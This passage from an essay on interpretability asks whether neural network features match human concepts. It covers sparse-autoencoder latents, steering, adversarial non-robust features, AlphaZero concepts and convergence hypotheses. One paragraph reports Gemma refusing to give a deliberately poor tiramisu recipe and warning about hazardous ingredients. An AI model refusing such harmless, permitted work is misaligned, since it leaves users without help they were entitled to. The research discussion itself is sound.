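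The rule for choosing latents favours recall, so it might select latents that are too broad. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the latent that had the highest F1 for each letter. The rule had already chosen that latent in 63% of the pairs, and the share of matches was still 5%. They also counted a latent as active at any value above zero, but a higher threshold might give a better match if a latent responds strongly to tokens that start with "b" and weakly to others.

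The latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and for most letters the extra tokens were especially likely to have the letter in second place. The latents seem to represent something like "this letter is near the start". This is easy to understand, but it isn't one of the 26 target concepts.

The description is also incomplete. The researchers compared the latents with four simple rules, such as "the letter is among the first two" and "contains the letter", and with rules written by a language model. All of the rules had an F1 of only 0.55 to 0.65 over the whole vocabulary. One rule for "b" scored 0.93 on a sample of new tokens but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

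A label can pass a prediction test and still fail badly on coverage because the test sample contains too few of the tokens that don't activate the latent. Suppose a rule accepts 97% of the tokens that activate a latent and 10% of those that don't. In a sample with equal numbers of each, F1 is 0.94. If the latent is active on only 5% of the vocabulary, F1 across the whole vocabulary is 0.50, because the wrongly accepted tokens outnumber the correctly accepted ones by almost two to one.

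A linear classifier trained on the same activations identified the first letter of 95.8% of new tokens, so the activations do contain information about first letters. But the SAEs don't represent that information with one latent per letter.

A group of latents can sometimes match a concept better than any single latent. Zhang and colleagues looked for the tench, a kind of fish, in SAEs trained on the outputs of an image model. The best single latent in one SAE had an F1 of 0.45. Counting a picture as a tench only if five latents were active at once raised the F1 to 0.77. A test of single latents can therefore miss a concept that a small group represents quite well.

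Another test is whether latents relate to one another as the matching human concepts do. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so the tokens that activate a latent for "st" should be among those that activate the latent for "s". Of 58,104 such pairs of prefixes, only 0.8% had two different latents with this relationship. In 39%, both prefixes had the same latent, and in 29%, neither latent's set of tokens contained the other's.

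Letters may be an unusually hard test. A language model receives whole tokens, so it has to learn how they are spelled, and most of its predictions depend little on which tokens start with "b". Features could match concepts such as "dog" better, but it is much harder to list every input that should count as an example of such a concept.

### Coffee and coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* is named after a feature labeled "coffee" that also responds to coffins. The two words share their first four letters but are unrelated in meaning. If most of the texts that strongly activate the feature are about coffee, a person or a language model would naturally label it "coffee", and the label would predict most of its activity. A tester would find the error only by thinking to try coffins or by testing the whole vocabulary.

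The study repeated Anthropic's main experiments on SAE features using public SAEs for Llama 3.1. It adopted two requirements. A feature should respond reliably to the concept, and changing the feature should change the concept in the output. Researchers often use the second requirement to check labels. They steer the model, which means setting a feature to an unusually high value, and see whether the model's answers change as the label suggests.

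Basic feature extraction and steering worked, but the results of steering depended heavily on the layer, strength and context. Features with similar themes were also hard to tell apart. A demonstration with a well-chosen feature and strength is therefore weak evidence of how the feature behaves in general.

Even successful steering can be hard to interpret. The study describes an example from Anthropic, whose researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street. The model normally answered "Walk." When they set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum value, it answered "Walk across the bridge." The feature makes the model more likely to mention a bridge, but someone using the concept of transit infrastructure to plan a route would mention a bridge only if there was one on the way.

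### Does a feature need the right role?

Both of the study's requirements come from Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). In his version, the second requirement concerns the concept's role in the network's predictions. For example, a part of the network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it. He focuses on what concepts do because there is little agreement about what they are. He leaves aside how people store or process concepts, so the network doesn't have to work like a brain.

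The random transformers show why a latent's activity alone isn't enough to establish that it matches a human concept. In a random network, a latent could activate on exactly the right tokens for the word "papers", but it couldn't play the role that the word plays for a reader, because the network can't predict text. The same problem can occur in a trained network, such as the earlier one whose activations separated cats from dogs although its task didn't require this.

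Taken literally, however, the second condition excludes some parts that the network uses. Suppose that a network has two dog detectors and outputs "dog" if either is active. If both respond to every dog, removing one changes nothing, so neither represents dogs by this test, even though removing both would stop the network from recognizing dogs. We could count the pair as a single part, but we would first have to find it among the roughly 50 million pairs in a dictionary of 10,000 latents.

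In another respect, the conditions are too weak. A part that is active on every input meets the first condition for every concept. If every calculation also depends on that part, it meets the second condition too, so it would count as representing every concept, from addition to French grammar. One could rule this out by also requiring that the manipulation leave unrelated abilities intact. The last test in Korznikov and colleagues' table has a similar requirement, since it rewards changing one fact without changing others. Their partly random dictionaries did about as well on it as the trained ones, so adding this requirement doesn't guarantee that individual latents match concepts.

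Requiring a feature to be active on every instance of a concept and nothing else would also be too strict, because people don't agree with one another that closely. Bau and colleagues asked one group of people to judge labels that others had written for neurons. In the last of the five layers tested, the judges accepted 91% of the human labels and 71% of the automatic ones, but in the second layer they accepted only 76% of the human labels. A fair test would compare how well a feature agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. First letters are an exception, because literate people agree almost perfectly about which letter a word starts with.

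A feature's role can also be a matter of degree. For example, Gurnee and colleagues' exchanges usually gave the right new answers for countries but not for numbers. Reporting which inferences a feature supports seems more informative than deciding whether it represents the concept.

The evidence we should require also depends on what we want to claim. To flag conversations about weapons, a company needs a feature that is active on those conversations and few others, whether or not the model uses it. But if the company claims that its model refused a request because the model recognised a weapon, the company needs evidence that changing the feature would have changed the decision.

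## Features without a human counterpart and arguments about convergence

A feature can fail to match a human concept for several reasons. It may respond to a pattern that people can't perceive, or to one they can perceive but have no word for, though they could perhaps learn it. It may also be a mixture of familiar things that looks strange only because the method used to find features divided the network into the wrong parts. Some researchers argue that networks will come to share our concepts as they improve, and some of these mismatches are stronger evidence against that than others.

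### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network get it wrong. For example, changing each pixel in a photograph of a dog by an amount too small to notice can make a classifier label it "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes these mistakes to non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the right answer but that tiny changes to the input can reverse.

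They treat a feature as a function f that gives each input a number, much as *Zoom In* does. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if this average becomes negative when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to every input.

For example, suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and photographs of cats contain a faint speckled pattern. The pattern makes 500 particular pixels lighter by 0.02 on average and another 500 darker by 0.02. Photographs of dogs contain the reverse pattern. If each pixel also varies randomly by about 0.2, nobody could see the speckles. But a network can add up the evidence from all 1,000 pixels, and the total gives the right class about 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can change every pixel by 0.04 can replace the cat pattern with the dog pattern, and the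 same total is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. A large patch that is 0.3 lighter for cats would hardly be affected, because the adversary could reduce the difference only to 0.26.

To show that networks learn from such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures whose labels looked wrong. For example, they slightly altered a photograph of a dog until an existing network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole dataset, trained a new network on the altered pictures, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

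Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In one version they chose the new labels at random, and in another they gave each class the label of the next class on the list, so all the cat images were labeled "deer".

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Original photographs with correct labels | 94.1% |
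| Altered pictures, random new labels | 62.0% |
| Altered pictures, label of the next class | 33.4% |
| Alterations that don't fool other networks, random new labels | 11.3% |
| Alterations that don't fool other networks, label of the next class | 7.8% |

With random labels, the visible content of the pictures is unrelated to the label, so a network that relied on it would get about 10% right. With the next class's label, a network that relied on visible content would label real cats "deer" and get almost everything wrong. The network in the third row still got a third of the photographs right, so it must have learned from changes that people can't see.

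These patterns also help explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If both networks have learned the same non-robust features, changing those features will mislead both.

Later work has limited the claim in two ways. The last two rows of the table use alterations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way from different starting weights. A network trained on these pictures learns almost nothing about real photographs. Crawford and colleagues call such alterations "adversarial bugs" because they exploit flaws in one set of weights instead of patterns in the data. To see how common these bugs are, they measured how much each adversarial example changed the answers of four other networks. About 40% of successful examples had little effect on the other networks when each pixel could change by up to 3/255 of its range, but only 0.2% did when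 the limit was 8/255. Because some adversarial examples are bugs, finding one isn't by itself evidence of a feature that people can't see.

The other limit is that non-robust features seem to be less widely useful than robust ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures containing only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier. They used four training methods: classification, matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could name the objects from what each network had learned, and compared this with networks trained by the same method on natural pictures. In the worst of the four cases, non-robust features gave 31% of the accuracy that natural pictures gave. Robust features gave 79%.

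Li and colleagues also tested non-robust features taken from networks trained by the other three methods, and found that these transferred badly too. They conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts than to real features. These features are real in the sense that classifiers use them to label new photographs correctly. But they are apparently of little use to networks trained on a different task, so they may reflect the training task more than the things photographed.

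It's also hard to separate robust features from non-robust ones. Crawford and colleagues trained an ordinary network on pictures made to contain only robust features. Under changes of up to 3/255, its accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original photographs. At 8/255, however, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while a network trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training) scored 61.6%. The network trained on the modified pictures had apparently still learned non-robust features. One explanation is that a feature people can see, such as the outline of an ear, consists of many small patterns that are predictive on their own.

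### Kernel eigenvectors as robust and non-robust features

The neural tangent kernel offers a way to look for these features inside a network. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, defined features by the kernel's eigendecomposition. As before, each eigenvector uᵢ gives a function sᵢ that scores any input, and kernel regression produces the output

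f(x) = (u₁·y)s₁(x) + (u₂·y)s₂(x) + …

where y is now the list of training answers. Because each term is a function of the picture, one can test separately whether it predicts the label and whether small changes to the picture reverse it. Tsilivis and Kempe used this approach to identify and visualise features that are useful but not robust.

A linear network shows why the eigenvalue might be related to robustness. Its kernel is x·z, and the score function for an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is

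s(x) = (v·x)/√λ

where v is the matching right singular vector. If an adversary moves the input a distance d along v, the score changes by d/√λ. With eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the same change therefore moves the second score ten times as far as the first. Directions along which the pictures vary little have small eigenvalues, so a small change can carry a picture from one end of the usual range to the other.

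Tsilivis and Kempe's results for adversarial training are consistent with this, although their networks were not linear. Networks usually learn the features with the largest eigenvalues first, and adversarial training made this tendency much stronger. The kernel also became nearly fixed much earlier than in ordinary training.

Loo and colleagues also studied adversarial training in 2022. Lin describes their work and Tsilivis and Kempe's as the closest predecessors of the eigenvector experiments on modular addition, since both visualised kernel eigenvectors in small image models. Lin had a different aim, which was to compare the eigenvectors with independently known features, whereas a term in the sum above can be useful and robust without matching any concept. Li and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because an eigenvector that predicts labels well in a classifier may be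 of little use to a network trained in another way.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

People can learn many patterns that they have no word for, although nobody can learn to see a change of 0.02 in a noisy pixel. Chess is a good test because some programs play better than any person, and players can show that they have learned something by finding better moves.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its activations for directions that represent concepts new to chess players. They kept a concept only if it passed two filters:

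- Teachability: another AI system could learn the concept.
- Novelty: the concept contained information that isn't present in human games.

People can't label examples of a concept they don't have, and the teachability filter helps with this problem. If a second system can learn and use the concept, that is some evidence for it besides the activity of the original feature.

The researchers then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept, together with AlphaZero's solutions. They gave these to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in classical, blitz or women's chess. The players tried to solve some of the positions, had a learning phase and then tried again, and all four did better the second time.

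Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. If the learning phase had no effect and each player were equally likely to improve or get worse, there would be a one in 16 chance of all four improving. Some of the improvement could also come from practice with this unusual kind of puzzle. A player could also find more of AlphaZero's moves without learning the concept behind them, for example by starting to consider quiet moves that experts usually dismiss.

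The researchers filtered out concepts that another AI system couldn't learn, so we can't use the study to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. It does give some evidence that the best players can learn a concept that is missing from human play.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that we should invent new words to refer to mach(ine) concepts. They think that even when a machine concept seems to match a human one, the two usually differ. If researchers label a neuron that tracks whether a text is positive or negative "sentiment", they may assume that it agrees with the human concept in cases they haven't checked, whereas a new word would remind them that it might not.

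A useful new word also cannot be too specific or too general. People would almost never need a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, while a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little. An exact description of a network's computation is too specific in this sense, and a description of its overall behaviour is too general.

Hewitt and colleagues tested a way to create such words. They added a new token to a language model's vocabulary and included it in ordinary instructions. They then trained only that token's vector, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

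In two of their experiments, the researchers taught Google's Gemma model new words for human concepts. One word meant "make sure the answer has this length". When ordinary instructions asked for an answer of several hundred words, Gemma never matched the requested length, but with the new word it did much more often. Another word stood for variety, which they tested by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69% of the time, but Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding it within 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

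In a third experiment, Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The word should stand for what Gemma, rather than a person, treats as good. When the researchers asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good.

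The examples suggest how Gemma's standard differs from ours. A good tiramisu recipe was effusive and used rich language. When the researchers asked for one that was extremely not good, Gemma refused to give a recipe and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma often scored refusals lowest, though few people would think of a refusal as the opposite of a good recipe.

Even with a word for a concept, someone still has to study the answers to work out what the word means, and it may combine several properties, such as enthusiasm, length and willingness to help. The researchers also chose the topic, answer quality, in advance, so the experiment shows how to refer to a model's version of a familiar concept but not how to find a concept that nobody has thought of.

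### Mixtures that only look strange

In superposition, one neuron may respond to both dog heads and car fronts, but later layers can often still distinguish them. When they can, the network isn't treating the two as a single category that only a machine would use. The linear methods produce similar mixtures, such as the eigenfeature that combined a constant with a cosine, or the eigenvectors that Lin had to rotate to recover the waves. Before deciding that a component has no human counterpart, researchers should check whether the same subspace contains more familiar directions, or whether a larger dictionary separates the parts.

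This check can also err in the opposite direction, because with enough words one can describe almost any vector as a combination of human concepts, as the algorithm that labelled CLIP's directions did. A better test is whether the proposed parts have separate effects. If a component combines dog heads and car fronts, removing the dog part should impair the network's recognition of dogs but not of cars. If the network always uses the two together and no change affects only one of them, the combination may be the network's own concept.

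### The argument for convergence

None of these cases shows that networks must have strange concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes it, language models and other cognitive systems converge on concepts similar to ours. The argument for this runs roughly as follows:

1. The world has structure that any good predictor must use.
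2. Human concepts track that structure.
3. Capable networks are good predictors, so they will share human concepts.

The claim about good predictors is plausible for some kinds of structure. Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and it is flipped in two batches of 100. Someone predicting the second batch from the first should work out which kind of coin it is, because no other information in the first batch will help.

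*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives general conditions under which one agent's concepts translate into another's, even if the two have different internal models of the same environment. In the coin example, the bias meets two conditions: the batches of flips are independent once we know the bias, and either batch alone is enough to work out the bias almost perfectly.

Another agent might use a different variable, Z, that also makes the two batches independent. Given Z, the bias we work out from the first batch is independent of the bias we work out from the second. But the two must be equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Z determines the bias. We can therefore translate the other agent's concepts into ours, whatever they are. In reality, a batch will very occasionally be misleading, but Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results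 still hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

The result is weaker than the argument for convergence requires. Z could contain a great deal besides the bias, and the agent might have no separate component for the bias. Many concepts may also not meet the result's conditions. Wentworth and Lorell think that people and AI systems already share many concepts in practice, but they acknowledge that the mathematics doesn't yet guarantee this.

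Non-robust features are a problem for the claim that good predictors all use the same structure. They help a classifier predict labels, but networks trained on other tasks make little use of them. The claim is therefore more convincing for a network trained to predict many different things than for one trained to classify ten kinds of object.

The evidence is also mixed on whether human concepts track the structure of the world. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that groups of people on different continents, with different languages and customs, independently form concepts for the same stable regularities. But it notes that concepts change their boundaries and sometimes split or merge as people learn more. Some concepts depend on what people want. A weed, for instance, is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so we couldn't identify weeds by studying only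 the plants.

A language model would still need the concept of a weed, because it has to predict what people write. Language models are therefore a poor test of the argument, since one could have a feature for weeds because it learned from people who have the concept, not because every good predictor would learn it. Systems such as AlphaZero, which was trained without human games, are more informative.

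Even if both claims are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because two networks can use the same structure but store it in different ways. In the example of red and blue eggs and cubes, a layer with separate directions for colour and shape contains the same information as a layer with one direction for each object. The second network can answer every question about colour without a component that matches "red".

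### Do the representations of different networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a related claim that is easier to test. The hypothesis is that networks trained on different data, including images and text, represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's idea of an underlying reality behind what we perceive.

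The main evidence came from pictures with captions. For each picture, Huh and colleagues found the pictures closest to it in a vision model's activations and the captions closest to its caption in a language model's activations. They then measured how much the two lists overlapped. For example, if each list has ten items and three of the pictures match captions in the other list, the overlap is 30%. Chance alone would give about 1% among 1,024 pairs. They found that more capable language models had a larger overlap with vision models.

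This result depends on the number of pairs. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with a million pairs instead of 1,024, the advantage of more capable language models became much weaker, probably because the larger test requires finer agreement. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a terrier may be whatever other dogs it contains, so two models can agree just by recognising dogs. In a collection of a million, they also have to agree on which terriers are most alike.

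It also depends on the measure. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all the similarities in a dataset, including those between distant inputs. If K and L are the kernel matrices of two layers, after subtracting averages, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 if the two matrices are proportional. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the original study found only a very weak trend with this measure, even among models of the same kind, such as two vision models.

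CKA can also be high for layers that have nothing in common. If two layers contain unrelated random numbers, with d dimensions each and n inputs, their CKA is roughly d/(d + n). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared 204 pairs of vision and language models with d/n between 0.19 and 8, a range over which the CKA of random layers would rise from about 0.16 to 0.89. More capable models tend to be wider, so they could seem to converge for this reason alone. After correcting for such effects, the study found little evidence that the overall structure converges, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained, both for images and for video. The study proposes a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which the representations of capable models converge on which things are close to one another.

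The most recent results are somewhat more favourable to convergence. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that newer language models continue the original trend, as long as the captions are clean and informative. The agreement between separately trained vision and language models can exceed that of models trained to match images with text, but it remains far below the agreement between two models of the same kind. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues more generally from these disagreements that what two models share should be described by the whole set of comparisons they pass, since a single score captures only one relation among the inputs.

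Even perfect agreement on these tests would be weak evidence about individual features. Rotating a layer's activations preserves all distances and inner products, so every input keeps its nearest neighbours and CKA doesn't change. But Bau and colleagues found that a rotation can destroy the match between neurons and concepts. The tests also compare networks with one another rather than with people, apart from the human influence on the captions.

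Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks develop similar algorithms, from strong universality, in which their representations also converge on one form. They find reasonable support for the weak version, such as similar circuits in different models, but consider the evidence for the strong version fragile. The argument that networks will share human concepts depends on something like the strong version being true and on the common form being the human one.

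### Networks that outperform people

Hewitt and colleagues argue against the idea that larger models will automatically close the gap between their concepts and ours. A weak network uses crude patterns, but as it improves, it learns distinctions that people also find useful. They accept that the gap may therefore have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance. But they expect it to widen with superhuman systems, because a network that surpasses people must be using structure that we haven't noticed.

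The AlphaZero study supports part of this view, since it found concepts apparently absent from human play. But better performance doesn't always require new concepts. A calculator outperforms people at multiplication by applying a familiar procedure faster and more accurately. A chess program could likewise win by applying familiar ideas to more positions than a person can consider.

Whether networks' concepts grow closer to human ones or further from them also depends on how we measure the overlap. Suppose a network has 1,000 concepts, and 900 of them are among the 1,000 that people use in some field. A stronger network has 10,000 concepts, including 990 of the human ones. It has 99% of the human concepts, up from 90%, but people share only 9.9% of its concepts, down from 90%. Someone looking for human concepts would report convergence, while someone examining the network's features at random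 would report divergence.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for a divergence inside a single network. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Using an adapted version of Schut and colleagues' method, they looked for a sparse vector v such that

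v·h⁺ ≥ v·h⁻

for as many pairs of positions as possible, where h⁺ is the activations for a position that contains a concept and h⁻ is the activations for one that doesn't. The concepts included control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to drive away. In the early layers, the vectors recognised well-defined concepts with an accuracy of 80 to 85%. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically between 50 and 65%.

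Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers develop alien representations. A simpler explanation is that the network may discard information about control of the centre after using it to evaluate a move, leaving only the evaluation in the later layers. A person who has decided on a move may also stop thinking about the reasons for it. The researchers' most flexible classifier did worse than the simple ones, scoring 67% for pawn play in the centre, compared with 86% for the sparse vectors. This suggests that they had too few labelled positions to detect complicated representations reliably.

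The vectors, which were trained on ordinary chess, also did worse in Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Their accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. A knight outpost is the same in both games, so the network's representation seems to be tied partly to familiar positions. This difference from the human concept doesn't make the network more advanced, because its play is also much weaker in Chess960.

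Comparing layers can't show what happens as networks become more skilful. A direct test would measure both shares in the example above for a series of networks, from beginner to superhuman level at the same task. It is fairly easy to estimate what share of human concepts each network has, but much harder to estimate what share of a network's concepts humans have, because researchers would first need a reliable list of the network's concepts.

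### Waves that mathematicians know

Whether a feature matches a human concept can depend on which people and which concept we have in mind. Networks that learn modular addition, for example, add with waves, which Lin calls Fourier features. Mathematicians recognise these waves, but nobody uses them to work out 20 + 15 on a clock with 29 hours. Most people would add the numbers to get 35, then subtract 29 to get 6.

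Calculating with one wave is closer to ordinary reasoning than it looks. With frequency 1, the sine and cosine give the position of a clock hand that moves one place for each hour. With frequency 12, the hand moves 12 places for each hour. On a 29-hour clock, it has moved 240 places by 20 o'clock, which is eight full turns plus eight places, so it points at place 8. Another 15 hours move it 180 places, which is six full turns plus six places, so it ends at place 14, where it also points at 6 o'clock. People could follow this procedure, though they would have no reason to, and combining several such hands to pick out the answer is even less familiar.

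These features easily meet the standards of labelling and prediction, because someone who knows that a feature is a cosine of frequency 12 can calculate its value for any input. In Lin's transformer, the leading eigenvectors also nearly covered the waves that the network used, though only as a group.

It is less clear whether the features have the right role, because that depends on which concept they are compared with. The network uses them as a mathematician would use waves, combining waves in a and b into waves in a + b with the standard trigonometric identities. But its intermediate steps don't match any step in the way most people add. For someone who has never learned trigonometry, the waves would be unfamiliar but possible to learn, as AlphaZero's concepts were for the grandmasters.
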